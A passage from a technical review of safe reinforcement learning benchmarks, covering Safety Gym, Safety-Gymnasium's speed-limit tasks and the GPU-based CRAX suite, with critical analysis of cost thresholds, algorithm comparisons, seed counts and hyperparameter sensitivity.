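| SAC with a barrier penalty | 26.41 | 64.6 | 0.06 |
| WCSAC | −5.09 | 42.03 | 0.16 |

None of the five algorithms met the cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian came closest but made no progress toward the goals, whereas Ray and colleagues had found Lagrangian policies with worthwhile returns in several Point environments. Eckel and colleagues used smaller networks and ten episodes per update instead of 30, which may explain the difference. In both studies, CPO ended with a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, but in Eckel and colleagues' study it had a much lower cost rate during training.

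CPO's final cost is also less reliable than it looks. Each policy had only ten test episodes, and the worse half had an average cost of 85.2. That is exactly twice the overall average, so the better half must have had no cost. An average of zeros and a few very high-cost episodes can vary widely from one test to the next.

### What a threshold of 25 means

In the 2019 experiments, an agent counts as safe if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of its time. Single episodes can be much worse, because the limit applies only to the average.

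Ray and colleagues do not derive their cost limit from an analysis of harm, and others have chosen much higher ones. Stooke and colleagues used 200 in their example with the oscillating Doggo, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* permits dangerous actions on 10% of steps in its Safety Gym tests, which is 100 in a full-length episode. An agent with an average cost of 60 would fail the 2019 test and pass both of these, so calling an agent "safe" in Safety Gym means little without stating the limit.

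In *AutoCost* (2023), two constrained algorithms reduced their average cost to 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but neither reached zero when the limit was zero. The paper links this failure to the indicator cost, which stays at 0 right up to the edge of a hazard. A robot one step from the edge has the same cost as one across the room, so the agent gets no warning and has to learn to anticipate the danger from earlier violations.

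### One number for every harm

The combined indicator treats all unsafe events as equal. A step in a hazard incurs the same cost as a step in contact with a gremlin, although in a real building the hazard might be a wet floor and the gremlin a person. A robot already inside a hazard also incurs no further cost on that step if it breaks a vase, so the agent has no incentive to avoid breaking vases while it crosses.

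Safety Gym returns a separate cost signal for each kind of event, so a designer could set one threshold for hazards and a much lower one for gremlins, with a multiplier for each. Ray and colleagues used a single constraint, which keeps the comparison between algorithms simple, but as a result their scores do not show which harms an agent avoided.

The cost signal also doesn't measure severity. Brushing against a pillar and ramming it at full speed both incur a cost of 1 per step of contact. A robot that crosses a hazard twice as fast even incurs half the cost, because it spends half as many steps inside. That may be reasonable for a patch of radiation, where exposure time matters, but not for a crowded walkway. Vases are a partial exception, because a moving vase adds cost on each step until it has practically stopped, so a harder knock can lead to a higher total. Users can also get graded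 costs by turning off the indicator setting, though the benchmark environments leave it on. *CRAX* addresses graded costs for contact.

### New layouts and free mistakes

The suite's main advance over the grid worlds is that an agent has to avoid obstacles in arrangements it has never seen. A policy that does well over thousands of random layouts has learned something general about steering around hazards. But the training and test layouts come from the same distribution, with the same numbers and sizes of objects, so the scores don't measure how a policy handles new kinds of obstacles or sensor failures.

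Ray and colleagues suggest two tests that the standard scores don't cover. The first trains an agent at level 1 and moves it to level 2, where the task is the same but the safety requirements are stricter. The second keeps the safety requirements and changes the task, to see whether the agent still behaves safely.

The suite measures harm during training, but the robot suffers no lasting damage. A Point run that exactly meets the target cost rate of 0.025 contains 250,000 unsafe steps, and a Doggo run at the same rate contains 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary algorithms that don't store past experience are inherently limited here, because they must keep having accidents to keep learning from them. They consider algorithms that store experience, or that learn a model of the environment, especially promising.

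Storing and reusing past steps does not seem to be enough on its own to keep cost low. The three SAC-based algorithms in the comparison by Eckel and colleagues do this, yet their cost rates on PointGoal1 were between 0.06 and 0.16, higher than those of the two algorithms that don't. Two of the three also earned far more reward, so part of their higher cost may come from moving around more.

### The software today

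OpenAI no longer maintains Safety Gym. The project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, labels it an archive with "no updates expected", and the code was last changed in April 2023. SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai* still listed it as archived in 2026. Safety Gym depends on mujoco_py, an older Python interface to MuJoCo, and OpenAI tested it only on Mac OS Mojave and Ubuntu 16.04. The tasks remain in use through Safety-Gymnasium, which runs them on newer software.

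## Speed limits and Safety-Gymnasium

In Safety Gym, a robot incurs a cost by running into things, whereas a speed limit needs no obstacles. The standard MuJoCo walking tasks already reward an agent for moving forward quickly, so a designer can turn one into a safety task by adding only a cost for exceeding a speed limit.

### Half the speed of an ordinary agent

In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) limited the speed of six robots. Each step has a graded cost equal to the robot's speed, which is $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$ for robots that move over a plane and $|v_x|$ for those that move along a line. They set each robot's cost threshold at half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached after training on a million samples.

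They used these tasks to test a new algorithm, FOCOPS. At each update it first works out an ideal new policy, ignoring the fact that a neural network has to represent it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the extra return and extra cost of action $a$ compared with the policy's average from state $s$, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the update larger. FOCOPS then trains the network to match this ideal policy. It updates the multiplier $\lambda$ with the usual Lagrangian rule, so its novelty is in the policy update.

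The table gives return and cost, averaged over ten seeds:

| Robot | Threshold | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,291 at 98.8 | 1,586 at 107.8 | 1,406 at 100.3 | 1,830 at 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,141 at 151.5 | 1,622 at 164.9 | 1,471 at 150.1 | 1,612 at 152.4 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,434 at 81.3 | 750 at 87.6 | 1,167 at 80.4 | 1,953 at 81.8 |
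| Humanoid | 20.14 | 471 at 18.9 | 4,062 at 19.2 | 3,953 at 15.8 | 4,530 at 18.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 29.7 at 24.7 | 21.2 at 28.6 | 20.3 at 23.9 | 31.9 at 25.3 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2,074 at 81.7 | 1,153 at 80.8 | 1,040 at 78.1 | 2,486 at 81.3 |

FOCOPS had the highest return on five robots. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return but exceeded the threshold by nearly 9%, which Zhang and colleagues single out as a failure. On Swimmer, it exceeded the threshold by about 17%.

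These costs must be discounted sums. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a control cost, weighted 0.1 in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, so its return cannot exceed the plain sum of its speeds, yet the returns in the table are about ten times the costs. With the discount of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used, the discount weights in a 1,000-step episode add up to 100, and HalfCheetah's threshold corresponds to a weighted average speed of about 1.52 meters per second.

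The first 300 steps carry 95% of that weight, so a robot can run faster later with little effect on its discounted cost. This seems to have happened when Zhang and colleagues tested the best FOCOPS run for each robot on ten new episodes. HalfCheetah's return of 2,184 implies an average speed of at least 2.18, while its discounted cost implies only 1.58. Three of the six robots also exceeded their thresholds, although the researchers had picked only runs that met them in training. Only Humanoid's excess, about 7%, was clearly beyond the margin of error.

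The Humanoid results need a different explanation, because PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS have almost the same cost but very different returns (471 and 4,530). Humanoid earns 5 points per step for staying upright, so PPO-Lagrangian's return suggests that the robot fell after roughly 90 steps, while FOCOPS's return requires it to stay up for most of the episode. Much of FOCOPS's lead on this robot therefore comes from better balance and is weak evidence of how well it handles a speed limit.

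### Rebuilding Safety Gym

Ji and colleagues made speed limits a standard set of tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, their 2023 successor to Safety Gym. They rebuilt the older suite mostly for practical reasons. Its interface to MuJoCo received no updates after 2021 and worked only with certain compiler versions, and it required an old version of a numerical library, which caused errors. They also found that Safety Gym's optional beam-based lidar missed objects close to the ground. Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly, installs with one command and renders images twice as fast on an ordinary processor.

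Because `step` returns the cost as a separate output, a program written for Gymnasium's five outputs stops with an error when it receives six.

The suite also adds vision and multi-agent tasks. In the vision tasks, the agent sees camera images of places such as a construction site or a racetrack instead of getting a separate, labeled reading for each type of object. In the multi-agent tasks, several agents each control part of one body, such as one leg of the four-legged Ant. They share a reward, but each can have its own costs and thresholds. A robot can be divided in many ways, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Tasks*, the developers worked out speed limits for only eight of them.

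In the manipulation tasks, two simulated hands pass a ball by throwing it. In one version, a forefinger joint can swing 20 degrees to either side, and each time step it spends beyond 10 degrees has a cost of 1. According to the documentation, a policy can work well in simulation and still damage a real hand by driving it too hard.

### Counting fast steps

Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks use the same six robots as the 2020 experiment but a different cost:

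$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_t > v_{\text{limit}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ji and colleagues criticize Safety Gym's indicator costs for discarding information about how serious a violation is, so it is odd that they chose an indicator here. The choice changes which behavior counts as safe. Suppose the speed limit is 1.5 meters per second, and leave out discounting:

| Speed over 1,000 steps | Sum of speeds (threshold 1,500) | Steps above 1.5 (threshold 25) |
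|---|---|---|
| 1.5 throughout | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1.6 throughout | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 3 for half the steps, 0 for the other half | 1,500 | 500 |
| 1.4, except for 25 steps at 5 | 1,490 | 25 |

The sum lets a robot sprint and then rest, which the count forbids. The count also turns a slight excess in speed into a large violation. A robot that always runs at 1.6 is 7% over the first threshold and 40 times over the second, so the size of a violation in one benchmark is a poor guide to its size in the other. Both measures permit the short burst in the last row, which is the fastest motion in the table and probably the most dangerous.

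### Results from the algorithm library

Ji and colleagues also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and tested it on 54 environments with a cost threshold of 25. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than ordinary PPO's, and its return was 45% lower. A limit at half of a PPO agent's speed is supposed to remove about half of the reward for speed, so the lower return doesn't indicate a weak algorithm.

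In Ji and colleagues' table, the constrained algorithms met the threshold in 44 of 48 results on the velocity tasks, although they write that all of them did. Three of the four exceptions are small, but TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid averaged 59.85 unsafe steps, more than twice the threshold. The navigation tasks were far harder. At their first level, more than half of the 160 combinations of constrained algorithm and task ended above the threshold. The researchers connect the difference to the random navigation layouts, since the velocity tasks always take place on the same empty ground.

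When several agents controlled each robot, the multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian met the threshold on seven of eight velocity tasks, and the multi-agent version of CPO met it on four.

Ji and colleagues checked their SafePO code against two other implementations, which may be the most useful comparison. On Humanoid, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's return in SafePO, 71% in a second library and 5% in OpenAI's older code. The eight constrained algorithms in SafePO all earned between 64% and 73%, so the choice of software mattered much more than the choice of algorithm on this task.

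### The best policy under a speed limit

In Safety Gym, an agent can often reduce its cost by finding a better route. Under a speed limit, reward and cost both rise with speed, so the trade-off between them depends essentially on speed alone. The best policy runs just under the limit, except on the 25 steps when it is allowed to exceed it, when it goes as fast as it can.

The speed limit makes it possible to estimate the highest return a safe robot could earn. Hopper gets 1 point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed. At the documented limit of 0.74, a full episode is worth about 1,740 points before small control penalties. Three SafePO algorithms earned between 1,709 and 1,717 with costs well below 25. If the experiments used that limit, these algorithms had almost no room to improve, and Hopper is no longer useful for comparing good algorithms with better ones.

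The same estimate for HalfCheetah is about 3,210, but Ji and colleagues report a return of 3,337 with only one unsafe step. They probably used a different limit from the documented one, at least for that robot.

Staying under the speed limit still poses some difficulty because speed varies within a stride. PPO's return of 121 on Swimmer implies an average speed of about 0.12, around half the documented limit of 0.23, but the agent still exceeded the limit on 171 steps per episode. An agent can avoid this by learning a smoother stroke without slowing down much. A Lagrangian method with the damped multiplier of Stooke and colleagues met the threshold on Swimmer while keeping 90% of PPO's return.

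### Limits that depend on a baseline

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, each limit is half the maximum speed of a PPO agent after a million training steps. Another build of the same Safety-Gymnasium page gives ten million. A better-trained agent usually runs faster, so these two recipes could produce quite different limits. The limits did change between the two versions of the tasks:

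| Robot | First version (m/s) | Current version (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |

The same speed can have very different costs in the first and current versions, even though the robot is equally dangerous in both. A Humanoid running steadily at 2 meters per second has no cost in the first version and the maximum cost in the current one. A Swimmer moving steadily at 0.1 meters per second has the maximum cost in the first version and no cost in the current one.

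The baseline also depends on the software. *On-Policy Algorithms*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, another safe reinforcement learning library, lists average returns from 749 to 3,839 on the Humanoid velocity task, while PPO earned 9,118 in SafePO. A limit set at half an agent's speed would be different for each of these agents.

A fixed speed limit based on the robot's stopping distance or the force of a collision would avoid this problem, but it might make some tasks trivial, since a robot that never learns to move that fast would automatically count as safe. Setting the limit at half the baseline's speed ensures that an ordinary agent will break it, which is useful for comparing algorithms, but this limit has no connection to harm.

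### Recent results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the cost threshold of 25. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) used it for four of the velocity robots in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the threshold, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. They report that FOCOPS and PCPO, a relative of CPO, earned more than IP3O on Ant and HalfCheetah but failed to meet the threshold. In SafePO, both algorithms stayed well below the threshold on both robots, and PCPO had the lowest returns of all. The two studies used different implementations, so the software again seems to have determined the ranking.

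In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained agents that receive their remaining cost budget as an input, so a user can change the budget without retraining. Their algorithm, UCP, penalizes only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget, so low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones. UCP matched or beat the other methods on all six velocity tasks and had much higher returns on 16 navigation tasks.

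Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried cost budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25. On the velocity tasks, a larger budget hardly changed the return, and even lowered it for some robots. The agents tended to use up the budget early by running too fast and then slowed down, which gained them little. PPO's HalfCheetah averages about 7 meters per second, so running 25 steps at that speed instead of at the 3.21 limit would add roughly 95 points, or 3%, to the return. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suspect that the change of speed also makes the robots less stable.

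The budget matters much more in navigation. When a simulated car had to reach goals among hazards, UCP's return rose from 26.2 with a budget of 0 to 33.3 with a budget of 25. It exceeded the larger budget in 9% of episodes. A variant with an ordinary limit on average cost had a return of 36.8 but exceeded the budget in 33% of episodes, even though its average cost of 21.1 was within that limit.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also set separate budgets for hazards, contact with vases and movement of vases, an option that Ray and colleagues had not used. In the harder version of the car task, an agent with a budget of 15 for each had a higher return than an agent with one combined budget (14.2 compared with 12.5) and a lower total cost (12.5 compared with 17.2).

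## CRAX: safety tasks on graphics processors

Safety-Gymnasium simulates its robots on a computer's central processor, which limits how many training runs a research group can do. Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in June 2026 to remove this bottleneck. CRAX simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor (GPU), the same chip that trains their neural networks. This speed made possible a large comparison of constrained algorithms, and experiments on how much the results of such a comparison depend on chance and tuning.

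### Eight tasks and eight bodies

The suite has eight robot bodies. Point comes from Safety Gym, and Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper are the usual MuJoCo walkers. The other two are Reacher, an arm with two joints, and Spider, which has six legs. The comparison covers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with one body for each task:

| Task and robot | Aim | What incurs a cost | What changes with the level |
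|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point | Reach a series of goals | Entering or touching hazards | More kinds of hazard, some of them solid |
| Push, Point | Push a block into a goal | Entering or touching hazards | The goal stands still, then moves, then moves faster |
| Circle, Point | Orbit a fixed point | Leaving a boundary, entering hazards | Tighter boundary; 0, 1, then 2 hazards |
| Reach, Reacher | Bring the arm's tip to a target | Any part of the arm over a hazard | 4, 7, then 10 hazards |
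| Pathway, Walker2d | Walk forward | Stepping into hazards, falling | Gaps of at most 6, 4, then 2 meters |
| Velocity, Humanoid | Run forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41, 1.06, then 0.71 meters per second |
| Lift, Spider | Walk forward | Putting certain feet on the floor | 2, 3, then 4 forbidden feet |
| Height, Humanoid | Move forward | Rising above a height limit | 1.30, 1.15, then 1.00 meters |

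The tasks use five kinds of cost: hazards, speed, height, contact with the floor, and boundaries. The cost threshold is 25 per episode in every task, but what it allows varies. In Velocity it allows 25 fast steps out of 2,000, and in Lift it allows 25 footfalls, counted step by step, in an episode of 500 steps.

### Costs that grow with the violation

In Safety Gym, a step inside a hazard costs 1 wherever the robot stands. In CRAX, a round hazard that the robot can pass through has a graded cost. If the hazard has radius $r$ and the robot is at distance $d$ from its center, the cost is

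$$2 \max(0,\; 1 - d/r),$$

which is 0 at the edge, 1 halfway in and 2 at the center. The robot therefore gets some information about which way is out. Costs from several hazards add up, so entering a second one is never free.

In CRAX, a robot incurs a cost of 3 for each step in which it touches a solid obstacle, which is more than it incurs for entering a forbidden area. The cost for entering a forbidden area depends on how far in the robot has gone, but the collision cost is the same however hard it hits the obstacle.

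The Height cost is similar. Leaving out a constant weight, it is $\max(0,\, h - h_{\max})/0.08$, where $h$ is the height of the robot's center of mass in meters and $h_{\max}$ is the limit. A Humanoid whose center of mass is 4 centimeters above the limit incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, and one 16 centimeters above it incurs 2.

Pathway uses a square instead of a straight line. A two-legged robot walks along a track with 100 round hazards, each with a radius of 25 centimeters, and the cost is

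$$c_t = \beta \sum_i \max_f \left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_f^{(i)}}{r_i}\right)\right]^2 + 5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{fell}],$$

where $d_f^{(i)}$ is the distance from foot $f$ to the center of hazard $i$. Only the deeper foot counts in each hazard. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives:

| Distance from the hazard's center | Cost per step | Steps that use up a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm (the edge) | 0 | no limit |
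| 20 cm | 0.04 | 625 |
| 12.5 cm | 0.25 | 100 |
| 5 cm | 0.64 | 39 |
| 0 cm | 1 | 25 |

Squaring makes the cost of shallow missteps very small. A robot could keep one foot 2.5 centimeters inside a hazard for all 2,000 steps of an episode and finish with a cost of 20, below the threshold. That may be right for a muddy patch, where a little contact does little harm, but it would be a poor model of the edge of a cliff.

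A fall adds 5 to the cost and ends the episode. A robot that falls at the start therefore has a total cost of about 5, a fifth of the threshold, and counts as safe.

### Lift

In Lift, the Spider has to walk without using some of its feet. The cost is the number of forbidden feet on the floor at each step:

$$c_t = \beta \sum_{f \in F} \mathbf{1}[\text{foot } f \text{ touches the floor}],$$

where $F$ is the set of forbidden feet and $\beta$ is 1 by default. At Level 1, $F$ contains the front left and back right feet. At Level 3 it contains all four corner feet, so the Spider may use only its middle pair.

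The Spider in CRAX can't stay safe by standing still, as a robot in Safety Gym always can. Standing normally on six feet incurs a cost of 2 per step at Level 1 and 4 per step at Level 3, so the Spider would exceed its budget for the whole episode after 13 steps at Level 1 or 7 at Level 3. It has to learn an unusual gait, and every failed attempt incurs a high cost.

No algorithm in the comparison managed this at Level 3. Plain PPO had a return of 15.6 with a cost of 135.9. All the algorithms that stayed below the threshold had returns between 0.0 and 0.1 and costs of about 1. Most likely, the Spider ended the episode almost at once, for instance by dropping to the floor, since a few more steps on its feet would have raised the cost above 1. P3O's return of 0.1 still counts as the best safe result on this task.

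### Simulation and learning on one chip

Usually, a central processor simulates a few robots and passes their experience to a GPU, which updates the policy but is idle much of the time. In 2021, Freeman, Frey and colleagues instead ran both jobs on the GPU with Brax, a physics library that trains standard walking robots in minutes. CRAX uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs, and usually advances 2,048 copies of a task in parallel.

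Tomilin and colleagues measured up to about 1 million steps per second in CRAX, compared with 3,000 to 20,000 in Safety-Gymnasium. At those speeds, a run of 500 million steps takes 8 minutes in CRAX and between 7 hours and 2 days in Safety-Gymnasium. They put the full evaluation at two weeks on a single GPU and estimate that it would take nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium. That estimate favors Safety-Gymnasium, since a thousand runs, fewer than the evaluation contains, would take more than nine months at 20,000 steps per second and over five years at 3,000.

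The size of the speed-up also depends on how the slower suite is set up. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which presents an earlier suite of tasks in a first-person video game, reports 180 frames per second for training PPO-Lagrangian on a Safety-Gymnasium task with default settings, compared with 53,985 in its own environment.

Algorithms that reuse stored experience gain less speed from graphics processors. On Reach, a full run in CRAX took 41 minutes with SAC, which reuses stored experience, and 13 minutes with PPO, which does not. Tomilin and colleagues compared the two kinds of algorithm on four tasks, and neither was clearly better.

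Another suite of this kind, *mjx-safety-gym*, is an open-source port of Safety Gym to the same physics engine, available on PyPI, a public index of Python packages. The maintainers of Brax, the software underlying CRAX, now direct users to newer tools for environments and physics and may keep Brax only as a learning library, according to a notice on its PyPI page.

To check that the new physics doesn't change the problem, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant speed-limit task in both suites, with ten seeds each. In both, returns settled near 3,000 and costs stayed around 25. CRAX reached that level after about 1 million steps and Safety-Gymnasium after about 1.9 million, but the two learning programs also differed. Goal and Push scores can't be compared between the suites because CRAX has more goals and denser hazards.

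### Short rollouts and whole-episode costs

Training at this speed creates a problem for cost limits in particular. With thousands of copies running, each one contributes only a few steps between policy updates, usually eight in CRAX. At eight steps per update, a 1,000-step episode spans 125 updates, so its total cost depends on many successive policies, most of which have been replaced by the time it ends.

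Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, measured how much this harms CPO in their own version of the Goal task on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. They ran 2,000 copies of the task for ten steps per update and gave CPO the cost of the most recently completed episodes. The final cost was 55 for the Point robot and 66 for the Car, against a limit of 25.

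Lim and Yoo fix this by starting the copies at different points in the episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 100 groups can start 10 steps apart, so that every batch contains all parts of an episode. Adding up the groups' average costs gives an estimate for a whole episode under the current policy. Staggering the starts alone brought the Point robot's cost down to 27. To get below 25, Lim and Yoo added a safety margin for sampling error, which cut the return from 14.6 to 7.6 with 2,000 copies. With 8,000 copies the estimate was more precise, so the margin was smaller and the return fell only from 21.2 to 18.8.

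They also found that massively parallel training generally earned less reward than ordinary training for the same number of steps. It still saves time, but comparing steps per second somewhat overstates how much.

CRAX's methods instead compare the average cost per step with $25/T$, where $T$ is the full length of an episode, so they don't have to wait for an episode to finish. This works well if episodes always run to the end, but a robot that falls ends its episode early and so gets a smaller total allowance. In Pathway, $T$ is 2,000 and the limit per step is 0.0125. If a robot falls before step 400, the fall alone pushes its average cost over this limit. The algorithm then keeps raising the penalty on a policy that would count as safe in the final evaluation. This may partly explain why some methods never learned to walk well in CRAX.

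### The comparison

Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven methods that take the cost into account, for 500 million steps per run and with ten seeds. Three of the seven are familiar: PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier, PPOPID adds the damping terms of Stooke and colleagues, and FOCOPS works out an ideal new policy before fitting the network to it. The other four work as follows:

- PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.
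- PPOSauté shows the agent its remaining cost budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
- P3O adds a penalty for exceeding the limit, and raises its weight by 10% after a violation and lowers it by 10% otherwise.
- CRPO improves the return while the cost is within the limit and switches to reducing the cost when it isn't.

The table shows how often, across the 24 combinations of task and level, each method had a cost below 25, and how often it had the highest return among the methods that did.

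| Method | Safe | Highest safe return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of cases but rarely had the best return. It was often more cautious than necessary. On Goal at Level 2, it had a cost of 7.3 and a return of 16.7, while FOCOPS used nearly the whole cost budget and had a return of 73.3.

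Nine of FOCOPS's 20 safe results come from Pathway, Velocity and Lift, where it failed at the task and was safe because it hardly moved. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, it had a return of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on a speed-limited Humanoid, where FOCOPS's return was almost ten times that of PPO-Lagrangian. The two experiments measure cost differently, but their results differ enough to suggest that settings and code matter more here than the algorithm's design.

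Plain PPO's wins on Pathway at Level 2 and Height at Level 1 have a simpler cause. An agent that ignores the cost still keeps it below the threshold of 25 on these tasks, so they measure ordinary learning. A lower threshold would make them safety tests. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

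CRAX also tests two ways to make the hardest levels easier to learn. Training on Levels 1 and 2 first helped on Pathway and Height and, for most methods, on Reach, but not on Goal. Starting from a policy trained without a cost limit helped on Pathway, where direct training tended to produce overcautious robots. On Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost threshold when started this way.

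### A tenth of a unit

In these results, a very small difference in cost can separate a safe algorithm from an unsafe one. On Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but failed with a cost of 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. A difference of 0.2 in average cost is too small to justify choosing one robot over another, particularly when the threshold is a convention.

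About a fifth of the costs for the seven safety methods lie within one unit of the limit of 25. This is expected, because the methods steer toward the limit and chance decides which side they finish on. If the limit were 26, three of the 24 wins would go to a different method: FOCOPS would replace PPO-Lagrangian as the winner on Goal at Level 1, and CRPO would replace FOCOPS on Reach and Circle at Level 3. FOCOPS and CRPO would then have five wins each. Reporting the size of the excess, as Ray and colleagues did for Safety Gym, would avoid these jumps.

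### How many seeds are enough

Because runs took little compute, Tomilin and colleagues could measure how results change with the number of seeds. The confidence interval around a mean was about 90% of the mean with two seeds and about 22% with five.

Many older comparisons used three seeds per task, including the Safety Gym results of Ray and colleagues and the later comparison by Eckel and colleagues. For the same spread, the standard formula gives an interval twice as wide with three seeds as with five, which would be about 44% here. The largest differences are probably still reliable, such as CPO's far higher violations in Safety Gym, where averaging over 18 environments also reduces the noise. Smaller differences on a single task, such as the gap of less than one point between SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with a barrier penalty on PointGoal1, don't support any ranking.

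Five seeds may not be enough either. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks. They used the resulting, nearly exact averages to check the confidence intervals that a smaller experiment would produce. When every task counted equally, the intervals became reliable only at 50 to 100 seeds, whereas highly cited papers often use one, three or five. Even with 100 seeds, the intervals averaged 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

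Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking usually takes too much computation, unless a run takes a few minutes and thousands of processor cores are available. CRAX runs are close to that short. Running all eight methods on all 24 combinations with a hundred seeds each would require 19,200 runs, which would take a little under four months on one GPU at top speed, though a well-funded laboratory could finish them in a week.

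Not all of CRAX's own results use the ten seeds. An earlier version of the paper used five, and for the methods in both versions, nearly all the Level 2 and 3 figures are unchanged. The extra seeds seem to have been used mostly for Level 1.

Some older Level 1 figures are also hard to reconcile with newer ones. PPOSauté's only win is on Reach at Level 1, with a return of 176.6. In a later test with the same listed settings, the same number of steps and three seeds, its return was 24.8. With that figure, FOCOPS would win instead. Chance is unlikely to produce a sevenfold difference, so the task or the code probably changed between tests.

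### One setting that reversed a ranking

Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of an algorithm's performance with particular settings, but it doesn't test whether those settings suit the algorithm. CRAX's default settings come from Brax, whose developers tuned them for walking robots in tasks with no cost signal, so Tomilin and colleagues varied them one at a time on three Level 1 tasks.

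The most important turned out to be a basic setting of PPO that has nothing to do with safety. PPO limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. At the default of 0.3, an action earns no further credit in an update once its probability has risen by 30%. (The usual name for this is clipping, but it is unrelated to the clipping of motor commands.) FOCOPS has no such setting. The returns on Push, after 300 million steps with three seeds, were:

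| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | – |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |

FOCOPS is far ahead with the default, but with 0.1 the other three algorithms all beat both it and the 71.2 it reached in its best configuration. Three seeds are few, but the change is too large to be due to chance. Half of FOCOPS's six wins in the main comparison come from Push, where the other algorithms ran with the unfavorable default.

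Another setting, the size of the bonus for keeping the policy random, had a similar effect. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 lifted the three PPO-based methods to about 70 or more and lowered FOCOPS to 29.3. Using 0.02 for every method would have reversed the ranking.

In the same tests, costs on Goal and Push stayed close to 25 under nearly all the settings for PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS. P3O's cost varied more and reached 49.8 on Reach. So tuning mostly affects how much return a method gets for its cost budget, and a finding that an adaptive multiplier keeps the average cost near the limit is more reliable than a ranking of methods by return.

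The unconstrained baseline has the same weakness. In the main comparison on Push, plain PPO had a return of 64.5 and a cost of 228, while PPO-Lagrangian with the better setting had a return of 81.2 and a cost of 24.9. An unconstrained agent can do anything a constrained one can, so its best possible return can't be lower, and the baseline must have been far from its best. A low baseline makes constrained methods look better than they are in every score that divides by PPO's return, including those in Safety Gym, and it can hide how much a safety limit reduces the achievable return.

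Differences in code add to the uncertainty, as in the Humanoid test by Ji and colleagues, who also report that CPO's ratio of average return to average cost was 0.56 in their own library but 0.27 and 0.17 in two others. If an algorithm's score can fall by more than two thirds between implementations, a published lead of 10% or 20% over a rival is weak evidence that the leading algorithm's central idea is better.

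### Learning from images

In the main comparison, the agents receive numerical observations. The Point robot gets 62 numbers, with separate readings for goals and hazards, as in Safety Gym. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the numbers with a 64-by-64-pixel camera image, the methods failed to learn most of the tasks.

The set-up may explain part of the difficulty. The agent receives a single frame, which doesn't show how fast a robot is moving, and in Velocity the limit applies to speed. The network that processes the images is also small and standard. The failure therefore shows that these methods don't work on images without changes, but it doesn't show how much a better network or better input would help.

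Algorithms that learn a model of the environment, which CRAX's comparison does not include, might also do better. *SafeDreamer* (2023) combines safe learning with a world model, a learned simulation that the agent can use to plan ahead. Its experiments on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks use forward and rear cameras.

The result matters because an agent that keeps its cost below 25 with labeled readings has only learned to avoid hazards that the readings already identify.

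### What the limit covers

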